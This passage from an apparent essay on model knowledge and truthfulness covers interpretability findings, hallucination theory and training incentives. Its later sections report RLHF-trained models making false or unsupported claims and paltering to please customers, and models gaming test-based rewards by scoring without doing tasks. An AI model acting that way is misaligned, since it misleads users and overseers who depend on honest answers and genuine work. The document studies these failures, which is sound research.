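Keeling and Street also deny that the user invents the character in the way that Chuck, the castaway in the film *Cast Away*, invents Wilson, a volleyball he befriends. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next. But two users can each predict whether an assistant will refuse a request, test the prediction and correct it in the same way. Keeling and Street conclude that the character plausibly has a mind of its own, which exists in the conversation and not inside any one model. They take no position on whether it is conscious, and their case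 depends on interpretationism, which they don't try to prove.

It also depends on there being no player. The coin-toss result makes this less certain, because preferences that show up when a model writes the user's lines don't belong only to the Assistant's part in the conversation. They might instead appear because the network's model of the Assistant also influences other text it writes. In that case there would still be no Roberta, but the character wouldn't be confined to the conversation.

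Congdon doubts that threads are unified enough to be interlocutors. Two different models could in principle write alternate tokens of a single reply, and he expects the result would still be coherent. A user can also tell an assistant to act as a villain, and the beliefs it expresses will change at once. We can describe this as one interlocutor, the thread, reversing its opinions, or as a new interlocutor, the villain, joining the conversation. The second description works better for assessing honesty, because it lets us judge the Assistant by what it wrote as the Assistant and exclude the villain's lines.

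### The library

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages us to think of ChatGPT as a speaker. We would be less likely to write that a library says so. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell and their colleagues Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think a model is more like a library than a speaker. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they argued that models are cultural and social technologies, not intelligent agents.

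In Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell uses "culture" to mean the useful information that people gather about the world and pass on to one another. Writing, print, libraries and internet search each changed how people pass it on, and language models are changing it again. Farrell and Shalizi also compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a mass of detail to something people can use. A price summarises what thousands of farmers and bakers know about wheat but leaves most of that knowledge out. A model summarises the formulas, conventions and stereotypes in human writing in a similar way.

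On this view, whether a model's text is truthful depends on its sources and on how accurately the model passes them on. A model correctly states that Canberra is the capital of Australia because the people who wrote about Canberra were right and the model reproduced their claim accurately. Only those writers can be honest or dishonest. Errors can come from the sources or from the transmission, and an invented citation is a particularly bad transmission error because no source contained it. A library may stock bad books, but it doesn't give readers books that nobody wrote, and it can show them which book a claim came from. A model without search usually can't identify the source of a claim.

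The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit models with more than this. They think models have "instrumental knowledge", gained by using next-word generation as an instrument, but distinguish it from the "worldly knowledge" that people have of how things are arranged and what causes what. A cook who knows the next step in any recipe has something like instrumental knowledge, but knowing why dough rises would also let her cope when the yeast is old. Yildirim and Paul think that models could acquire some worldly knowledge too, to the extent that their tasks make it worth having.

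An obvious objection to the library view is that models can solve new problems, which a library can't do. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so no library held the solutions when models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Gopnik and her colleagues had expected models to be poor at useful innovation, because models learn from what people have written and not from the world. Children learn by experimenting, and Programmable Mutter reports that they do better than models at discovering new causal relationships. But an agent that runs a program and rewrites it when it fails is also experimenting, although only on a computer.

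Defenders of the view can reply that mathematics doesn't require contact with the physical world and that, as Farrell himself says, combining old templates in new ways can be very valuable. But if combining templates includes finding an original proof, it is hard to see what human mathematicians do beyond that. The comparison with a library works much better for facts that nobody could work out by reasoning. A model can't deduce where Australia's parliament is, however good it is at mathematics, so it has to get that from somebody who knew.

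## Have models learned about the world or only about text?

A model can learn from text by people who knew where Australia's parliament is, and then answer "Canberra" when asked for the country's capital. It may have learned only that "Canberra" tends to follow "the capital of Australia is", or it may have learned something about the city that it can also use to plan a trip or notice a wrong address. It would give the same answer in either case.

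A model that has learned only which words go together might, in the simplest case, hold a huge tally of how often each word follows each phrase, such as "dog" or "cat" after "The best pet is a". A more refined version would add rules of thumb about which kinds of words appear near each other. Such a model should do badly when familiar things are described in unfamiliar wording, and researchers who examine its internal activity should find nothing that tracks the things described.

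If a model has learned about the things that text describes, some inner state should change when those things change, even if the wording hardly does. Altering that state should alter what the model writes, and the model should be able to use it for new tasks. Evidence could count against either view, and the answer could differ between subjects such as chess and chemistry.

### Why prediction might require knowledge, and why shortcuts might do

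Pietsch compares training with experiment. An experimenter finds out what matters by changing one circumstance at a time, and a large collection of text contains the same phrase in many different circumstances. For example, in a passage that leads up to "the water boiled at", replacing a kettle with a saucepan doesn't change the temperature that follows, but replacing a beach with a mountain top does. A model trained on thousands of such passages will learn to use the altitude and ignore the pan, and altitude also affects the temperature at which real water boils.

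Pietsch argues that models pick out causal structure in text this way, and that this structure matches the world if the training text is well chosen. That condition matters a great deal. In a collection of astrology columns, the month of birth makes the difference to a person's temper, so a model trained on them would pick out a causal structure that doesn't match the world.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives another reason. People refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in hundreds of languages and by many descriptions, and a model can predict what they write next more easily if it links all of these to one internal representation. In 2024, researchers found such a representation in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to phrases like "the colored bridge in SF" and to pictures of the bridge. After the researchers raised its activation to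 ten times the normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form.

The same reasoning explains why models take shortcuts. Training reinforces a distinction only if it improves predictions, so where a crude cue predicts as well as knowledge would, training doesn't push the model to acquire the knowledge. Adding other pressures to training can help. For example, the network that learned to add by moving around a circle switched from memorised answers to this general method only when training also penalised large parameters.

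### The board inside Othello-GPT

The Othello experiment of 2023 was influential partly because everyone could agree on what the "world" was. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. A list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square now, because the disc there may have changed colour several times.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on such lists but left out every game that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still produced legal moves in those games, so it can't just have been repeating memorised games. Using their probe, the researchers also recovered the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they edited that representation, the network's moves changed.

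Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that a probe can find something in a model that the model doesn't understand. A clever program could find the jet stream in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for it, but nobody would say the climate model understands jet streams. The first successful Othello probes were small neural networks, so they may have worked out much of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this concern later in 2023. Simpler probes had failed to distinguish black discs from white, but they worked almost perfectly when used to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours").

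Nanda's team found that the network relied less on its board near the end of a game, probably because simpler cues are good enough when few squares are empty. Other researchers found that it also used narrow rules alongside the board, including one that applies only when somebody plays on square A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

A harder test is whether a network can use the board for something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained their own Othello networks, then gave every position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. After a little further training on labelled examples, a network that uses the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, while one that had never been trained on the game scored 0.71. The transformer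 trained on Othello was worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

The reason seems to be that it lumped together positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were often the same as those on the real board.

These findings are compatible with Li's. The network uses its internal board, but only for the task it was trained on. A person who had learned the game could use the same knowledge to count the discs or say who was winning.

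### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

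They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. The program found a different nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on the mass of one body and not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

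*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the way Vafa's team turned coordinates into tokens. The team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network began with no information about which intervals were neighbours. It had learned this only roughly by the end of training, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

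Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make the network more robust. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less well.

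So prediction can lead a network to Newton's forces, at least when the designers choose a suitable setup. But the network with the longer memory made better predictions, so anyone judging the two by their predictions would have chosen the one with the poorer grasp of why planets move. Even that network had learned something about planets and not only about the numbers that record their positions, since an ellipse is the shape of an orbit.

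### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether ordinary language models distinguish what can happen from what can't. For example, someone can cool a drink with ice or, less commonly, with snow, but cooling one with fire is impossible, and cooling one with yesterday makes no sense. The sentences differ by one word, and all four kinds are about equally frequent in written text, so counting phrases shouldn't be enough to separate them.

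The researchers recorded a model's internal activity at the end of each sentence. They subtracted the activity for one kind of sentence from the activity for another and averaged the differences over many pairs. The average gave them a direction that runs, for example, from improbable to impossible. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activity lay further along that direction. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 85% for improbable and impossible events, where guessing would give 50%. The method worked much less well on models with fewer than two billion parameters.

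The directions also worked on other researchers' sentences, including some that described things impossible for different reasons, such as a person being born with wings. They could separate "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words.

People disagree about some cases, such as whether someone could stay awake for five days. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used a sentence's position along three of these directions to predict how people would classify it. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the statistical model predicted that 67% of people would call staying awake for five days possible, and 53% did. For cleaning a cloud, it predicted 9% and the actual figure was 5%, while a prediction based only on the sentence's probability was 57%.

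The researchers fitted this statistical model to people's answers, so the match shows that the information is available inside the network, but not that the network uses it. They have only preliminary evidence that changing the network's activity along these directions changes what a language model writes.

A sceptic could say that the models have merely learned what people tend to write. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that the probabilities models give to whole sentences already distinguish the four categories to some extent. A useful test would include cases where common intuitions about physics are wrong. If the inner directions matched those intuitions, the models would have learned more than word counts, but they would have learned what people believe about the world rather than how it works.

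A brain-scanning study gives the sceptic more support. According to Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales* (2026), James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki compared the brain activity of 30 people reading 108 sentences with the internal activity of eight language models. Some sentences used nearly the same words in different roles, for example by swapping who bites and who is bitten. All eight models represented these sentences as more alike than people judged them to be.

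*Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей* (2026), a Russian report on the study, gives the models' correlations with activity in the brain's language areas. For pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, the correlation was about −0.05 for the language models and 0.07 for a model that explicitly encodes who did what to whom. Both figures are tiny. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, it did better than its internal activity would suggest. A network may carry the information about who did what while most of its activity reflects which words are present. That would fit Lepori's result with the teacher and the laptop.

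### Languages nobody has written

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the parrot claim, which holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, explain everything a model writes. They described fictional languages in ordinary English without giving examples. The languages had features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so patterns learned from the training text would often lead a model to the wrong output.

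Some tasks required a translation that the researchers could check against an answer key. Others tested whether a model would change how it related words to one another when a rule required it, or whether it would treat a feature it was told to use differently from one the prompt only mentioned. The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each of four models, and ran one of them both with and without written-out reasoning.

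For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The weakest results came from a Llama model that had only been pretrained, but even its outputs moved in the right direction.

These are early results from part of a larger project, and the models often made mistakes. Still, the results are hard to explain by surface patterns, because those patterns made the correct outputs unlikely. Following an unfamiliar rule may also be pattern matching, only more abstract, but people match patterns in this sense too, so the word "parrot" would not distinguish models from people. The experiment provides less evidence about knowledge of the world, since the prompt gave the models everything they needed to know about these languages.

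### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 and found several processes running in parallel, whereas a child usually adds 6 and 9, carries the one and then adds the tens. One process put the answer at roughly 92, another worked out that it ended in 5, and a third worked out that its last two digits were 95. Together they gave the right answer.

The rule for the last digit is a real principle that holds for every pair of whole numbers, while the estimate of the size is a rule of thumb. Combining them is different from recalling a memorised sum or using the method taught in school. Beckmann and Queloz think models are generally a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. People use rules of thumb too, but they can often notice when one is misleading and set it aside.

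Mechanisms in a model that respond to an argument's content can override those that handle its logic correctly. Researchers have found a part of a model that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, whatever its subject. But the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms responded to the content.

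Asking a model to explain itself may not reveal which mechanism it used. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had models improve computer programs and say why their changes worked. In compiler optimisation, where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. In tuning the settings for machine-learning training, where they could observe more, their success rate was 30 points lower. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both cases. The study covered only two kinds of task, so the gaps may differ in size on others, but it shows that a model can produce a good result without a good explanation, or the reverse.

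### Betting against a model

If different phrasings of a question trigger different mechanisms in a model, the model will sometimes contradict itself. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this to define understanding in a way that would allow either side of the debate to be shown wrong.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 when asked formally and 0.5 when asked casually. A trader could buy a bet on the claim at 0.50, sell the same bet at 0.70 and keep 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. A trader can also profit if the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't add up to one. By Dragonevskiy's definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who combines at most k logically related claims can guarantee a profit above ε. A smaller ε means better understanding, and a larger k means a harder test.

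Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers were nearly consistent within one question format, but a trader could make up to 0.15 per unit staked by exploiting inconsistencies between formats or between a claim and its negation.

More data would not necessarily help, because even a perfect predictor of text can fail this test. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. These probabilities correctly predict what the text will assert, but they make no sense as a view of the world, because the style of a question has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

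Extra training can reduce the problem. When Dragonevskiy penalised a model for losing money to such a trader, its contradictions over negation fell about a hundredfold. Half the runs ended with uninformative answers, but a further penalty for poor calibration fixed this. The 7-billion-parameter model seemed consistent partly because it was almost certain about nearly everything.

Dragonevskiy accepts that consistency is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. A perfectly consistent astrologer would pass a consistency test. Most people would fail it to some degree, so the test is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether they understand at all.

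### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think understanding consists of seeing connections. They divide it into three tiers: conceptual understanding, state-of-the-world understanding (of facts) and principled understanding. They place the bridge in the first tier, the Othello board in the second and modular addition in the third. Their scheme extends to the other findings roughly as follows.

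| Finding | Tier | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | Conceptual | Says little about what else the model knows of the bridge |
| Possible and impossible events | Conceptual | May reflect people's intuitions more than physics |
| Othello board | State of the world, updated with each move | Hard for the network to use on new tasks |
| Modular addition | Principled | A tiny network with a single task |
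| Orbits in Liu's networks | Principled, as ellipses or forces | Predicted numbers, not tokens |
| Orbits in Vafa's network | Short of principled | Tokens hid which positions were close together |
| 36 + 59 | Principled in part | Also relies on rough estimates |
| Invented languages | Unclear | The researchers examined only the outputs |

The invented languages are hard to assign to a tier because the tiers concern processes inside a model. Following a new rule from a description resembles what Beckmann and Queloz call fluid understanding, a grasp of a principle that a model picks up during use. The circle method for addition is "crystallized" because the network learned it in training and can't revise it afterward.

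A model can be on different tiers for different subjects, and even for different steps of one answer. So the tiers are more useful than a single verdict on the model, but finding that it uses a principle in one task is weak evidence that it does so in another.

### What an inner model shows about meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye held that a belief about something requires inner units that correspond to it and vary with its properties. Othello-GPT has such units for the squares of an Othello board. This weakens the argument that training on tokens can produce only beliefs about tokens. We can also compare the board these units represent with the real position and count a disc of the wrong colour as a mistake.

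The network's inner model doesn't settle whether its tokens mean squares. One version of Othello-GPT learned from games that a computer had generated by making random legal moves, so there was never a physical board for its inner states to be about. Those states would correspond equally well to a grid of lamps that switched on and off by the same rules. If they are about Othello, that is probably because of where the sequences came from and how people use them, as externalists would expect. An inner model provides neither the contact with things that the octopus lacked nor the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

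An inner model also needn't represent anything real. A network could in principle learn an accurate map of Middle-earth from Tolkien's books, with consistent distances that help it predict the next sentence, just as it could learn a map of Australia from atlases and travel guides. The two maps might be equally detailed and useful for planning a journey, so the network would need something besides the maps to distinguish the real place from the fictional one.

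## What training rewards

A network trained on Tolkien's books and on atlases will learn to distinguish Middle-earth from Australia if the distinction helps it predict text. Likewise, pretraining rewards distinguishing true from false if that helps predict text. Post-training adds rewards for answers that people like and for answers that pass a check. These rewards favour truth only as far as the people or the check can detect it.

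### The cost of a prediction

Developers score each prediction in pretraining by its log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01, so a confident mistake is very expensive. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss:

L = E[−log p̂(x)]

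Here x is a piece of training text, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E is the average over all such pieces. The formula does not depend on whether x is true.

Suppose that in a certain context 75% of texts name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 25% name Sydney.

| Probability given to Canberra | Loss if the text has Canberra | Loss if the text has Sydney | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
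| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.16 |

The expected loss is lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.75, the share of texts that name it. A model that gave Canberra, the correct answer, a probability of 0.99 would do worse than one that split its probability evenly, because its loss would be 4.61 whenever a text named Sydney. So even if a model had perfect information about Australia, pretraining would push it towards giving Sydney a probability of 0.25. At a temperature of 1, it would then write "Sydney" one time in four.

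Always picking the most likely token works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training text. It would give "Canberra" here, but it gives a wrong answer when most of them make the same mistake.

A model can also use the context to tell careful sources from careless ones. Suppose half the texts are reference works, of which 1% name Sydney, and half are hasty posts, of which 49% do. The overall share is still 25%, but a model that can tell them apart can give Sydney a probability of 0.01 in reference works and 0.49 in hasty posts, which cuts its expected loss from 0.56 to 0.37. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning which sources get capitals right, but equally for reproducing the mistakes of hasty posts when the context looks like one. A developer who wants true answers can then use post-training to make the model write more like the careful sources.

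### Why error-free text would still produce errors

Removing every falsehood from the training text would not stop a model from producing falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It could have done this even if its training text contained no wrong date for him.

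Their explanation starts with a task that seems easier than writing, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. We can use a language model as the sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the model can't separate the two groups, it can't concentrate its probability on the valid statements, so it will sometimes write the others. Kalai and colleagues prove that

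err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of test statements it misclassifies as valid or invalid. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the probability threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

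Suppose a model must give the birthday of a person whose birthday its training text never mentioned, and "I don't know" is not an option. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the valid date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 363/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, so the bound is almost exact here.

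The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to lead to more errors in the model's output. The bound is useful only when δ is small and errors far outnumber valid answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise the model could reduce its log loss by rescaling the probabilities of those statements. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ and predict text badly. Obituaries give dates, so a good predictor must assign a high probability to a date appearing, even when it cannot determine which one.

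How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text, and we can estimate that from the facts that appear there only once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If 20 of a collector's 100 butterflies belong to species she has caught only once, her next catch has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and it appears many times.

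The full theorem subtracts three corrections from that 20%. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, two of the corrections are about half a percentage point each, and the third is δ. The theorem also assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and that it can be stated in only one way. Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but capitals fit them less well because a city's size and history give some clue to whether it is a capital.

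Other errors come from a poor model and disappear with a better one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", its answers in ten trials were all 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out before answering and counts reliably, though spelling would not help it answer a question about a stranger's birthday.

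Kalai and colleagues' proof covers any system that developers fit to the statistics of text, including one that produced whole paragraphs at once. Critics who blame falsehoods on next-word prediction are therefore slightly wrong about the cause, which is that the model reproduces how often people write things.

### Whether every model must produce falsehoods

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

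The proof shows less than it seems to, because Mohsin and colleagues constructed its "correct answers" to defeat the models, and nothing shows that facts about birthdays or capitals are like those answers. It also counts any output that differs from the constructed answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is unavoidable only in models that have had no training after pretraining. They describe a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it would predict text poorly. On this account, a developer can reduce falsehoods after pretraining by accepting a model that predicts human writing less well. The size of the reduction depends on what post-training rewards.

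### Rewards from people

Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters can recognise or look up. *Machine Bullshit* examines a case in which the user cannot check the model's answer.

Kaiqu Liang and his co-authors used an imaginary online shop, where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer wants a certain feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or did not cover it. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

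| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The second and third rows are the worrying ones because their claims are unsupported or false. When information was missing, the share of answers that indicated this fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The association between the facts and the model's claims dropped from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. Satisfaction rose at the same time, and more than 80% of answers received the top rating.

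The researchers also wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. Their Bullshit Index, whose name comes from Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth, compares a model's claims with its beliefs:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

For each statement, p is the model's belief, meaning the probability it gives to the statement being true, and y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false. The correlation between them is

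r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the opposite, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

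After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The models' measured beliefs stayed closer to the facts than their claims did. The researchers conclude that the main problem was the models' lack of commitment to reporting the truth, rather than confusion about it.

The researchers use "belief" to mean the probability of the first token in the model's reply to a multiple-choice question. A sceptic can accept the numbers, as with Ren and colleagues' honesty test, and see only a mismatch between two kinds of output, but that mismatch would still matter to the customer.

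The index also has a weakness as a measure of indifference, because it rises when a model asserts nearly everything, even if the model's beliefs alone determine what it asserts. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that asserts the likelier half of the statements and denies the rest scores 0.13, while one that asserts the likeliest 90% scores 0.48. The models made many more positive claims after RLHF, so part of the rise in the index may reflect a lower threshold for asserting a statement. The percentages in the table don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence.

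The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and their training rewarded satisfaction at a point when the customer couldn't find out the truth. Large developers use many other rewards, so the percentages can't be used to predict what a current assistant would do in a shop. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward depends on how an answer sounds and the rater can't check whether it is true.

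The study also measured paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when an assistant praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk. Checking each sentence for truth would not catch this. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and its estimated harm to the customer's decision nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale.

### Rewards from a checker

Some training rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each attempt. The program may compare a final number with an answer key, run code against a set of tests, or check a proof. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the attempts that passed.

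A proof checker is the strictest of these. The model writes the proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Confident or elegant phrasing makes no difference. If the theorem does not follow from the axioms, no attempt will pass, so the reward depends on the mathematical facts, whereas the customer's satisfaction did not depend on the facts about 5G. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

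Tests for code are weaker because they cover only some inputs. Suppose a function should determine whether a year is a leap year, and the tests use 1996, 2023 and 2024. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four will pass but be wrong about 1900. Because the reward depends on passing the tests, a model can be rewarded for wrong code. Models sometimes exploit such gaps. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання* reports that in tests by the company Gray Swan, the rate at which models got a high score without doing the task ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

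Grading with an answer key checks even less. If the program compares only the final number, a model that makes two errors that cancel out earns full reward. Training improves the written reasoning only to the extent that better reasoning leads to more right answers.

Training on checked answers also leaves out many subjects. It can't teach a model a birthday that was missing from the training text, and no program can decide whether a summary of a novel is fair or a piece of advice is wise. Habits from checked problems may carry over, so that a model that has learned to test its code might also look up a date before stating it, but the reward guarantees nothing outside the problems that the program can mark.

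### The value of a guess

Most checkers, like many school exams, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so it scores best by always guessing.

A penalty for errors makes guessing worthwhile only when the answer is likely enough to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and no answer earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. That is more than zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

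Kalai and colleagues think that right-or-wrong grading is a main reason hallucinations survive post-training. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of these was SWE-bench, which has models fix real software and grades each fix by running tests. On all nine, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that has the same information but answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

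This argument about incentives depends on how closely developers follow the benchmarks. Benchmarks affect a model's parameters only indirectly, when developers choose between versions partly by their scores. Training on checked answers also often gives zero both for a failed attempt and for admitting failure. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that searches and finds nothing can still score higher by guessing.

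Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but adding a penalty for errors and stating it in the instructions, as some exams do. The Indian engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. The instructions need to state the penalty because it determines how sure a model should be before answering. A model that answers only when it is fairly sure would score lower than one that guesses more often if the penalty is light, but higher if it is heavy. If every question states its penalty, one model can adjust to each and get the best score on all of them.

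A more direct remedy is to have the model state its confidence in its answer and to score that confidence. Developers could do this with the log loss, which in pretraining rewards a model for predicting what the text contains, by applying it to whether the model's own answer is correct. The model would then minimize its expected loss by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance were 10%, its expected loss would be 0.33 if it stated 10% confidence and 2.08 if it stated 90%.

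### How often current models guess wrong

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors on difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

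In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions from *AA-Omniscience* that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 but has the highest accuracy, at 68%. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions and Carbon to about 5%. But Carbon got only about 59% right and declined to answer most of the rest. Which model looks better depends on the size of the penalty for wrong answers.

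| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |

A model told about the heavier penalty might answer fewer questions, so the last column is only a rough guide. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model that makes over four times as many errors.

Gemini 4 Carbon's top score of 54 is low mostly because it left questions unanswered. When it did answer on this test, it was right more than nine times in ten. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information.

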